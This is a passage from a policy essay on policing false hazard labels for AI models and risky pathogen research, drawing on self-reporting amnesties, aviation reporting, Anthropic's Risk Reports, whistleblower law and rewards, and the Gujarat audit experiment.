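Even so, this kind of liability mainly enforces candor. The Midas Project objected to OpenAI's failure to do what it had promised for models rated High, not to the rating itself. Without such promises, a company could rate every model High without making anyone safer. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, noted that the law lets companies write their own safety plans and change them as needed. The unfairness arises because low ratings are poorly policed, so regulators should audit those more closely instead of excusing developers from their commitments.

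A short grace period would be reasonable if new evidence moved a model already on the market to a higher label, because safeguards take time to build. It wouldn't have helped OpenAI here, since the company chose the rating before release and could have waited.

### Why confession should be cheap

Some developers will discover that their label is wrong, or come to regret a false one. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain that a regulator can persuade wrongdoers to come forward, without making the original offense more attractive, by charging them about as much as they would expect to lose by staying silent.

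Suppose 20 of 100 laboratories have wrongly chosen a low label. A regulator audits 5 of the 100 at random, recognizes any wrong label it examines and imposes a $2 million fine. The expected fine for a wrong label is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. The regulator then offers to accept slightly less than $100,000 from any laboratory that confesses before an audit.

| | Without the offer | With the offer |
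|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that confess | 0 | 20 |
| Audits needed to keep a 5% chance of an audit | 5 of 100 | 4 of 80 |
| Wrong labels the regulator learns of | 1, on average | 20 |
| Expected fine for a wrong label | $100,000 | Slightly less than $100,000 |

All 20 laboratories confess because they expect to pay slightly less that way. The offer hardly weakens deterrence, since a laboratory tempted to mislabel in the future still faces almost the same expected fine. The regulator needs one fewer audit and learns of 19 more wrong labels. People who dislike risk also gain, because they exchange a small chance of a large fine for a certain small one. Robert Innes pointed out in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999) that wrongdoers who come forward can also start repairing the damage sooner. For a mislabeled virus, that would mean moving it into a safer laboratory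 before anyone is infected.

The discount in this example has to be about 95%. If the regulator only halved the fine, each laboratory would have to pay $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. When audits are rare, modest leniency for cooperation will attract only laboratories that think they are about to be caught.

Wrongdoers also differ in how likely they are to be caught, and they may learn more about their chances after the offense. One laboratory director may discover that a technician is about to call the regulator, while another knows that nobody suspects anything. *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* studies this situation and finds that, in a simple case, the best discount for confessing shrinks as these differences grow. If a generous discount is always available, offenders can wait and confess only if they seem likely to be caught, which makes the offense less risky.

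A larger difficulty for hazard labels is that a developer that admits its label is wrong must start paying H, the cost of the high label, on top of any fine. The hypothetical AI developer expects to lose $2.55 million by staying silent, so it wouldn't confess even under a complete amnesty if the high label would still cost it $100 million. Reducing or waiving the fine will mainly attract developers for whom the high label costs little, or those who have already used the model or finished the experiment.

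The US pathogen policy of July 2026 discourages confession. It offers no reduction in penalties for self-reporting, and even an innocent scientist who promptly reports an unexpected hazard must stop work. The virologist in the earlier example faced a five-year ban and had a 12.5% chance of being caught. If she confesses to a false statement, her ban under the theory should be about seven and a half months, which is 12.5% of five years. She would also lose whatever remained of her grant. An agency could reduce that loss by letting her spend the remaining money on safer experiments, while still stopping the dangerous work.

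### The chemical amnesty of 1991

EPA once offered lower penalties to American chemical companies that admitted failing to report hazards. It had found that some companies were avoiding their duty to report substantial risks under the Toxic Substances Control Act. When animal studies showed tumors or birth defects, these companies weighed the results against other evidence and decided that they had nothing to report. EPA wanted them to submit serious findings before doing that evaluation. Companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, which it denied. They also complained that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files.

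EPA responded with a one-time amnesty, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company had to sign up before the program's audit began and agree to examine its files. It would then pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects on humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million, and would face no further penalties for reporting those studies late. A company official had to certify that the final report was complete, and EPA could still seek ordinary penalties for any reportable study the company left out. At the time, TSCA allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, so failing to report one study for five years could in theory lead to a fine of more than $45 million.

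The $1 million cap kept down the cost of a thorough search. A company reached it after submitting 167 animal studies at $6,000 each and could submit any others for free. After that, it had little reason to argue that a doubtful result in its files didn't count.

About 125 companies had registered and submitted thousands of studies by October 1992, when the part of the program on toxic effects ended, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). For comparison, EPA received about 16,500 substantial-risk notices in total between 1977 and September 2006, according to its web page *Basic Information*. Companies had evidently withheld a great deal of evidence despite the threat of large fines. Some had probably been confused about the rules, since participants asked so many questions that EPA issued further guidance during the program.

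The amnesty did not get companies to disclose everything. DuPont had evidence in 1981 that PFOA could reach a worker's fetus, but EPA still lacked it in 2001, when a lawyer for people living near a DuPont plant supplied it. A regulator also can't repeat an amnesty too often, because companies would learn to wait for the next one.

EPA also used capped audits in individual cases. In 1998 it accused Hewlett-Packard of violating the same Act. The company paid $112,750 and agreed to audit its other facilities, with its liability for any violations it found capped at $600,000. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, the company later paid the full $600,000.

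An AI regulator could copy this approach. It might give developers six months to review the test logs of every model they have released, charge a small fixed sum for each alarming result they had not reported, and apply ordinary penalties to anything they withheld. Developers would still have to pay for any safeguards the results made necessary, so they would disclose more about old models than about their most profitable ones.

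### EPA's Audit Policy

In 1995 EPA adopted a permanent policy, known as the Audit Policy, of reducing fines for companies that report their own violations of environmental law. A company that finds a violation through a systematic internal audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. Without a systematic audit, it can still reduce that part by 75%. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

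EPA can also recover whatever money the company saved by breaking the rule. This stops a company from profiting from a violation and then confessing, but it makes confession less attractive. An AI developer that had saved $40 million by keeping a wrong label for six months, and would have to repay it all, would not come forward if it was unlikely to be caught. Regulators could recover the full saving from deliberate offenders and forgive part of it for developers that made an honest mistake.

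In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to use the policy to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. A discount therefore seems to work best where companies already feel some risk of being caught. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that reported violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted their attention away from these facilities, which was reasonable on this evidence.

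Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) also points to a limit. Among facilities that promised to police themselves, those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. The violations companies reported under the policy tended to be minor, such as missing paperwork rather than illegal emissions, and a false hazard label worth $100 million would be a much more serious thing to admit.

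### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who broke a rule inadvertently and filed a report within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The program excludes crimes and accidents.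 Pilots, controllers and others have filed about two million reports.

A pilot who reports a mistake gives up very little, because the flight is over and the airline doesn't have to ground its fleet when one crew misreads a chart. But an AI company that reports a dangerous ability may lose a product. Aviation's approach therefore suits individual researchers reporting accidents and near misses better than it suits companies deciding how to label a model.

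Airlines have a separate program for disclosing their own violations, and the Southwest Airlines case showed that it can protect careless airlines. In March 2007, Southwest told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying some of them for days, with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, and later found cracks in several. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the local FAA office had repeatedly accepted Southwest's disclosures without making sure the airline had fixed the underlying problems. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only in 2008, after two of its inspectors had raised concerns, and Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

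Programs that offer leniency to developers who disclose a wrong hazard label should withhold it until an inspector has confirmed the correction. A developer that reports a wrong label but keeps selling the model without the safeguards the correct label requires should lose the protection.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic took a more radical approach in February 2026, when it dropped the rule that a finding of danger would automatically trigger a pause. The new policy separates risk assessment from the company's plans for reducing risk. Risk Reports describe the danger, a Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's own safety goals, and a set of industry-wide recommendations covers measures that Anthropic thinks every developer should adopt but that it won't promise to adopt alone.

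Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and any internal model it thinks poses significant additional risk. Anthropic must assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to existing dangers, and explain why it decided to proceed. If it proceeds partly because the marginal risk is low, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission.

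A Risk Report could conclude that the danger is unacceptably high and still defend releasing the model. Karnofsky expects staff to be more honest in these reports for that reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also argues that the old policy got results mainly by making a safety goal public and well known inside the company. On this view, embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews can motivate people without the threat of a pause.

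Williams and Freund of GovAI at first viewed the change rather negatively. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that a report describing the same danger while defending a release won't provoke the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will drop their commitments without publishing anything comparable.

Williams and Freund became more favorable after considering Anthropic's alternatives. The company could have kept the promise and fallen behind its competitors, or kept it formally and used an escape clause later. The escape clause would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of what the company will do. They especially value the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release, and they know of no other frontier company that explains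 its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

Their main remaining criticism is that Anthropic still judges itself. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the company has significantly redacted it and the model is "highly capable", meaning it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. A company whose models are less capable can publish a badly biased report without any outsider seeing the evidence.

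Anthropic has removed a powerful reason to hide bad findings, but the findings now have less effect because a Risk Report doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. The company still has reasons to soften a report's conclusions, since an alarming report could worry customers and attract regulators. In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that, in his opinion, Anthropic had not yet proceeded with a high-risk system, so the new arrangement had not been tested in the hardest case. The clearest evidence that it works would be a report concluding that a commercially important model was dangerous.

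Governments could attach consequences to such a report without making them automatic. A finding of hazard could start a review by a public body, which would have 30 days to choose among measures such as extra monitoring, restricted access and a halt. Developers would have less to fear from reporting a hazard honestly than under a policy that always requires a pause, and the public would get a review as well as a report. The pathogen policy's automatic halt is safer in the short run, but it gives scientists a reason to interpret a doubtful result as expected.

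*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that a goal motivates people best when it is "ambitious but achievable", which is a useful rule for setting the consequences. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for weapons without a target of that kind. But a developer that decides for itself what is achievable can make the target too easy, so the public body should also set the safeguards.

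### Safe harbors for auditors and researchers

In AI, most proposals for safe harbors concern people who check the developer's work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, recommends safe harbors for third-party evaluators. These protections would raise q, the chance of catching a wrong label, rather than lower H.

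Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities often have to behave like attackers, which may violate the company's terms of service and put them at risk of losing their accounts or being sued. Professional auditors could be sued if a critical report lowers the company's share price, and an audit firm is usually much smaller than the company it examines, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The firm might sensibly turn down work on the most dangerous systems, where an independent opinion would be most useful.

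Brundage and colleagues propose protecting people who test in good faith under published rules, disclose their findings responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. The protection would cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, but people who claimed it would have to show that they had met these conditions. Companies could offer much of this protection by contract before any legislature acts, as software companies already do for researchers who report security flaws. Brundage and colleagues also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm within the scope of an audit.

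Brundage and colleagues are much more skeptical of protecting developers. Some reformers would limit the liability of developers that submit to an audit. Brundage and colleagues think the case for such a limit is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best practices could not plausibly have prevented. A broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing" and make almost everyone worse off. In the labeling inequality, such a shield would reduce F and R for developers with wrong labels as well as right ones, and could weaken the deterrent to dishonesty.

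A safe harbor for hazard labels should protect specific acts, such as adopting the high label or reporting a mistake before an investigator asks. It shouldn't protect a developer merely for having an audit or a safety policy, because a careless company can buy a policy document cheaply, while a company that adopts the high label must install the safeguards that label requires.

### When the high label costs too little

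If the high label placed almost no burden on developers, they would start using it for harmless work. Similar overuse has occurred under California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. A warning sign costs very little, and a business that omits one risks a lawsuit, so warnings appear in hotels, parking garages and many other places where the danger may be negligible. People have learned to ignore them.

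The same could happen with hazard labels. A developer with a harmless model might see a 1% chance that an auditor will wrongly judge it dangerous. If $51 million is at stake, the expected loss is $510,000, and the developer will adopt the high label whenever it costs less than that. Reviewers would then have to search for the dangerous models among many harmless ones. In pathogen research, unnecessary high labels would also fill scarce laboratories with experiments that didn't need to be there.

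Keeping the cost of safeguards in H prevents much of this, since few developers will install expensive protections for no reason. A precautionary label could also have a review date, when the developer would have to present new evidence and an outside body would decide whether to keep the label. The high label should remain if the evidence is still unclear. If it had expired automatically, Anthropic would have benefited from failing to settle how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was.

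## Protecting and paying insiders who report a false classification

A developer that deliberately misclassifies a hazard will rarely confess, even for a reduced penalty, but its employees might report it. The people who ran the tests know the results and may have heard the argument over how to describe them. An outside auditor could need months, and the power to demand documents, to learn the same things.

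Protecting these people is also cheap for the public. The government needs an office that can receive reports and investigate the credible ones, but it doesn't have to inspect every developer. In the labeling inequality, H > q(F + R), insiders raise q, the chance of being caught. If n people know that a label is false, and each has an independent chance r of reporting it,

q = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 20 such people and a 2% chance that any one of them reports, q is 33%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, q rises to 64%. Real colleagues influence one another, and officials may ignore a report, so these figures are only illustrative. Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. The hypothetical AI developer saves $100 million by using the wrong label, so even with q at 64%, its penalty and other losses would have to exceed about $156 million to deter it.

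### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

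Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to press coverage and say the law offered little protection.

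In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. If that failed, they wanted employees to be free to go public. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline.

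Nobody showed that the agreements had concealed a false hazard label. But an employee who knew of one would have had to choose, as Kokotajlo did, between keeping $2 million and being free to speak, and most people would keep the money.

### What the laws cover

The dispute helped persuade legislators to write protections specifically for AI workers. The table compares California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, with the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, and with the European Union's rules.

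| | California | Proposed federal act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders and some others |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft of advanced AI | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act |
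| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can act | The employer, the EU's AI Office or a national authority; the public in limited cases |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Set by each member state |

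An older California law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and misleading the public about catastrophic risk is now a violation. An engineer who knows that a published rating contradicts the test results is therefore protected if she reports it, whatever her job. The state's narrower protection for safety staff matters mainly for dangers that break no rule. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, warns that nobody yet knows how many employees count as safety staff. A court could include everyone who works on information security or only a small team.

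A risk also counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI fears that employees who can't estimate the harm will stay silent. This is less of a problem for labels about biological weapons, because their thresholds already concern mass casualties. Employees would find the estimate harder for a label about automated AI research, where the harm is indirect and nobody can say which incident would cause it.

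The law does not cover contractors. Early drafts did, along with board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to satisfy opponents. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate the results, so the state law does not protect some of the people most likely to notice a false label.

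Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a firing. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. California deals with this problem by shifting the burden of proof once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway.

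The penalties are weaker. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Lawyers disagree about what the employee can recover. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long, expensive litigation, while LawAI expects that an employee who wins her case could recover damages.

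It is also unclear what would happen after a report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. The attorney general must publish anonymized summaries of the reports each year, but only from 2027, so there is no public count yet.

The federal bill would fix several of these problems. It covers contractors, requires no minimum number of deaths, and prevents companies from using exit agreements or mandatory arbitration to strip people of its rights. But as of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no action since the bill was referred to a committee in May 2025. That same June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

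The EU's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 where people who work with an AI developer can report it anonymously, in any official EU language, and receive replies. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. An employee in San Francisco can use the channel but would struggle to enforce the European protections against an employer in California.

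### Reporting inside the company

Many employees would rather report a false classification to a manager than to a government, and a company can correct a label faster than a court can. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for their safety staff. The company must update the person who reported every month and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. In its 2025 scaling policy, Anthropic went further in one respect by promising not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

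Internal channels seem to be useful in other industries. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at American public companies. Companies whose employees used these systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The study doesn't prove that the reports caused this difference, because employees may trust hotlines more at companies that are already well run.

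Anonymity is hard to preserve when only a few people could have written a report. LawAI points out that California's law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the author. An internal channel is also little help if the executives who approved the false label control it. Employees therefore need the right to report directly to the government, which both the California law and the federal bill provide.

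### Becky McClain and Pfizer

The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research contains no whistleblower clause. Laboratory workers on federal grants are still better protected than most AI employees, because an older federal law, section 4712 of title 41, forbids grant recipients from punishing employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employees can report to Congress, an inspector general or a manager, among others, and don't need to name a rule that was broken. The law doesn't cover privately funded research.

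In the early 2000s, Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at Pfizer's research center in Groton, Connecticut, complained about laboratory safety, including a colleague's use of an engineered lentivirus on an open bench. Scientists modify lentiviruses, a family that includes HIV, to carry genes into cells. McClain developed attacks of temporary paralysis and came to believe that the virus had infected her. Pfizer denied that her work had made her ill. She went on medical leave, and Pfizer ended her employment in 2005.

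McClain tried to find out exactly what she might have been exposed to. She says Pfizer withheld the virus's genetic details as a trade secret, and that federal workplace safety officials did not make the company hand them over. She sued in 2006. The court threw out her claim that Pfizer was responsible for her illness, but in April 2010 a jury found that the company had retaliated against her for raising safety concerns and awarded her $1.37 million.

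The verdict in McClain's suit against Pfizer came about five years after she lost her job, too late to change how anyone handled the virus. The jury had to decide why the company dismissed her, not whether the experiment needed stricter containment, so the scientific dispute remained unresolved. A retaliation suit can compensate an employee without correcting the hazard classification. McClain won under Connecticut law, and an employee in a state with weaker protections might have had no case.

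### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets an insider sue over the false statement itself. Its *qui tam* provisions allow a private person to sue someone who has cheated the federal government and to keep part of the money recovered. The United States Government policy does not mention such suits, but its clause declaring compliance material to payment makes them easier.

Suppose a technician knows that a virologist signed a false negative attestation and received a $2 million grant. The technician's lawyer files a complaint under seal, so the university doesn't see it, and gives the evidence to the Justice Department. The department has at least 60 days to investigate, and often takes years. If it takes over the case and wins, the technician receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the technician can continue alone and receive 25% to 30% of any recovery.

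In 2012 a federal appeals court counted the full value of a research grant as the government's loss because false statements had helped a scientist obtain it. With triple damages, a $2 million grant obtained this way could lead to a $6 million judgment, and a technician who brought the suit would receive between $900,000 and $1.8 million. Joseph Thomas, a former employee who sued Duke University, received $33.75 million of the $112.5 million settlement. The False Claims Act also entitles an employee who suffers retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay.

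The Act covers some evasive answers as well as outright lies. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about how pharmacies reported their prices, the Supreme Court held that liability depends on what defendants actually believed, so they can't escape it by finding a reasonable interpretation of a vague rule after the fact. A scientist who privately thought her project was dangerous gain-of-function research therefore couldn't defend a false classification by pointing to the policy's vagueness. Her colleagues might be the only people who could testify to what she thought.

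An honest difference of opinion may not count as a false classification. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), an appeals court held that a doctor's certification that a hospice patient was terminally ill was not false just because other doctors reasonably disagreed. Another appeals court rejected that rule the next year. Judges could well treat a scientist's prediction about a virus like a doctor's prognosis, in which case an insider's chances would depend on where she sued.

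The private suits face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that they give private citizens executive power that belongs to officials. Other courts had upheld the suits for decades, and the whistleblower and the government appealed. If the challenge succeeds nationally, the materiality clause will still help government lawyers, but insiders will lose the power to sue and the reward.

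### Whether rewards work

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 were discovered. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person reported being fired, quitting under duress or being given significantly different duties as a result.

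Rewards appeared to make a large difference. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and insiders can sue for a reward under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in other industries. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as how many clerks see the bills in health care. The sample also includes only discovered frauds.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, supports the conclusion with a better design. It uses court rulings that made False Claims Act suits more attractive in some parts of the country than in others. Where the incentive rose, insiders filed more suits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. If rewards mainly attracted opportunists with weak cases, those shares should have fallen.

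A hazard policy needs to prevent fraud, not only expose it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers people who report securities violations 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether this deterred fraud in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Some companies were already exposed to similar state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the federal program changed less for them. Compared with those companies, the newly exposed ones became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud.

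Jetson Leder-Luis found much larger effects in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), a study of Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans. He took four kinds of billing that whistleblowers had challenged and compared spending on each with spending on similar services that no suit had targeted. The suits produced about $1.9 billion in settlements, but over five years they saved Medicare roughly $19 billion, mostly because providers stopped submitting such bills. He chose successful suits, so the average suit probably saves much less.

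These are good reasons to expect rewards to reduce deliberate false labeling. But accountants have detailed standards for recording revenue, and Medicare can check whether a patient met its conditions for treatment. A hazard label often has no comparable standard, so insiders will find it harder to show that a label is false, and the fear of being reported will deter less false labeling.

No AI law in the table offers a reward. Under California's law, a reward based on the usual formula would be small, since 30% of the maximum $1 million fine is $300,000. Kokotajlo risked losing equity worth more than six times that. For a 30% share to match his equity, the fine would have to be at least about $6.5 million. A regulator could instead pay a fixed sum from a public fund once it had confirmed the report, with the sum large enough to replace several years' income. A fixed sum would also avoid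 excessive rewards under the EU's percentage-based fines, where 30% of the hypothetical developer's $600 million maximum would be $180 million.

### What an insider can't report

Even a generous reward does little about most labels that are too optimistic. An evaluator may think that a model gives novices significant help with a weapon, while her manager reads the same trial and disagrees. If the manager's view is sincere and not unreasonable, the company has probably not broken the law, because California exempts good-faith statements. The evaluator needs only reasonable cause for her belief to be protected, even if she is wrong. But if she knows that her manager is sincere, she may have no violation to report. To be protected, she would then need to qualify as safety staff warning of a catastrophic danger.

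The federal bill would protect her more clearly, since it covers failures to respond to a danger, but it would not make the company's label illegal. In the labeling inequality, q would rise while F, the penalty, stayed at zero, so the company would risk only lawsuits and damage to its reputation. In many cases nobody would report anything, because insiders may consider the final label reasonable, as Karnofsky did at Anthropic.

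Insiders can do somewhat more about missing tests. If a company skips a test it promised in its published framework, an employee can report the breach without proving that the model is dangerous. But if the framework is vague, she has no clear breach to cite. A laboratory worker faces the same difficulty if her supervisor never runs the experiment that would have revealed a hazard.

Protecting and paying insiders works best against deliberate false classification, because several people usually know about it and the records can prove them right. Developers can respond by telling fewer people. If only 3 employees know that a label is false instead of 20, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does (q) falls from 64% to 14%. Companies also have a legitimate reason to restrict access to weapons tests, since the results could help an attacker. A regulator could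 require at least one person outside the product team to see every result and sign the classification.

Secrecy also creates a legal risk for the person who reports. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law may not qualify. Telling the press is riskier still, and publicizing a method of making a virus more contagious could do more harm than the false classification. Confidential reports to officials with the right expertise and security clearance would avoid most of these problems. California already exempts whistleblower reports from its public records law.

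Finally, if managers fear that any doubt could reach a regulator, they may discourage staff from writing doubts down. Companies do react to legal risk this way. In 2023 Judge James Donato found, in an antitrust case, that Google left employees to decide whether to preserve their chats, although the law required it to keep relevant evidence. Some moved sensitive conversations to chats that were automatically deleted after 24 hours. An AI company that did the same with discussions of its evaluations would lose some of the internal criticism that makes labels more accurate, and an honest insider would have less evidence to offer.

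Regulators can limit the damage by requiring a written record of each classification, including any dissent, and by punishing companies that fail to keep one. They should also not treat a recorded doubt as proof that the company lied. A record with no disagreement about a difficult case would then look more suspicious than one in which two evaluators argued for the high label and a third gave reasons against it.

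## Classification by evaluators whom the regulator pays

Insiders can expose a hazard label they know is false, but many low labels come from a sincere, optimistic reading of unclear evidence. A regulator could address those by giving the evidence to an evaluator who gains nothing from a low label. The evaluator could check the developer's classification or classify the hazard herself.

Having a stake in the answer biases people's judgment even when they are honest. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had people play the two sides of a lawsuit over a traffic accident. Everyone read the same file and could earn a bonus by accurately predicting what a judge would award. People playing the injured man still predicted much larger awards than people playing the driver he was suing. The gap shrank by more than half when participants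 learned their role only after reading the file. An AI company's staff are like the participants who learned their role first, because they know which side they are on before they see any test results.

An outside evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays still has an incentive to withhold bad news, because the developer can replace her with someone who won't report it. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. The regulator therefore has to choose the evaluator and control the payment. Developers can still provide the money, as long as each pays into a common fund and the fee doesn't depend on the result.

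### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for this remedy comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

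In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

The researchers assigned an auditor at random to each of the 233 plants. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

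Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system without warning the plants' auditors. The table shows the results, calculated from the study's estimates for all pollutants combined.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
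| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors in the old system had also reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but in the back-checks, only 19% were in that range. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

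About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. But the dirtiest plants had made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit was only 2.7 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

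The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Plants slightly over the limit rarely faced closure or a power cut, while plants at more than ten times the limit usually did. So honest reports changed what plants did only where a severe penalty was likely. An honest evaluation of an AI model would likewise do little if the developer could ignore it.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

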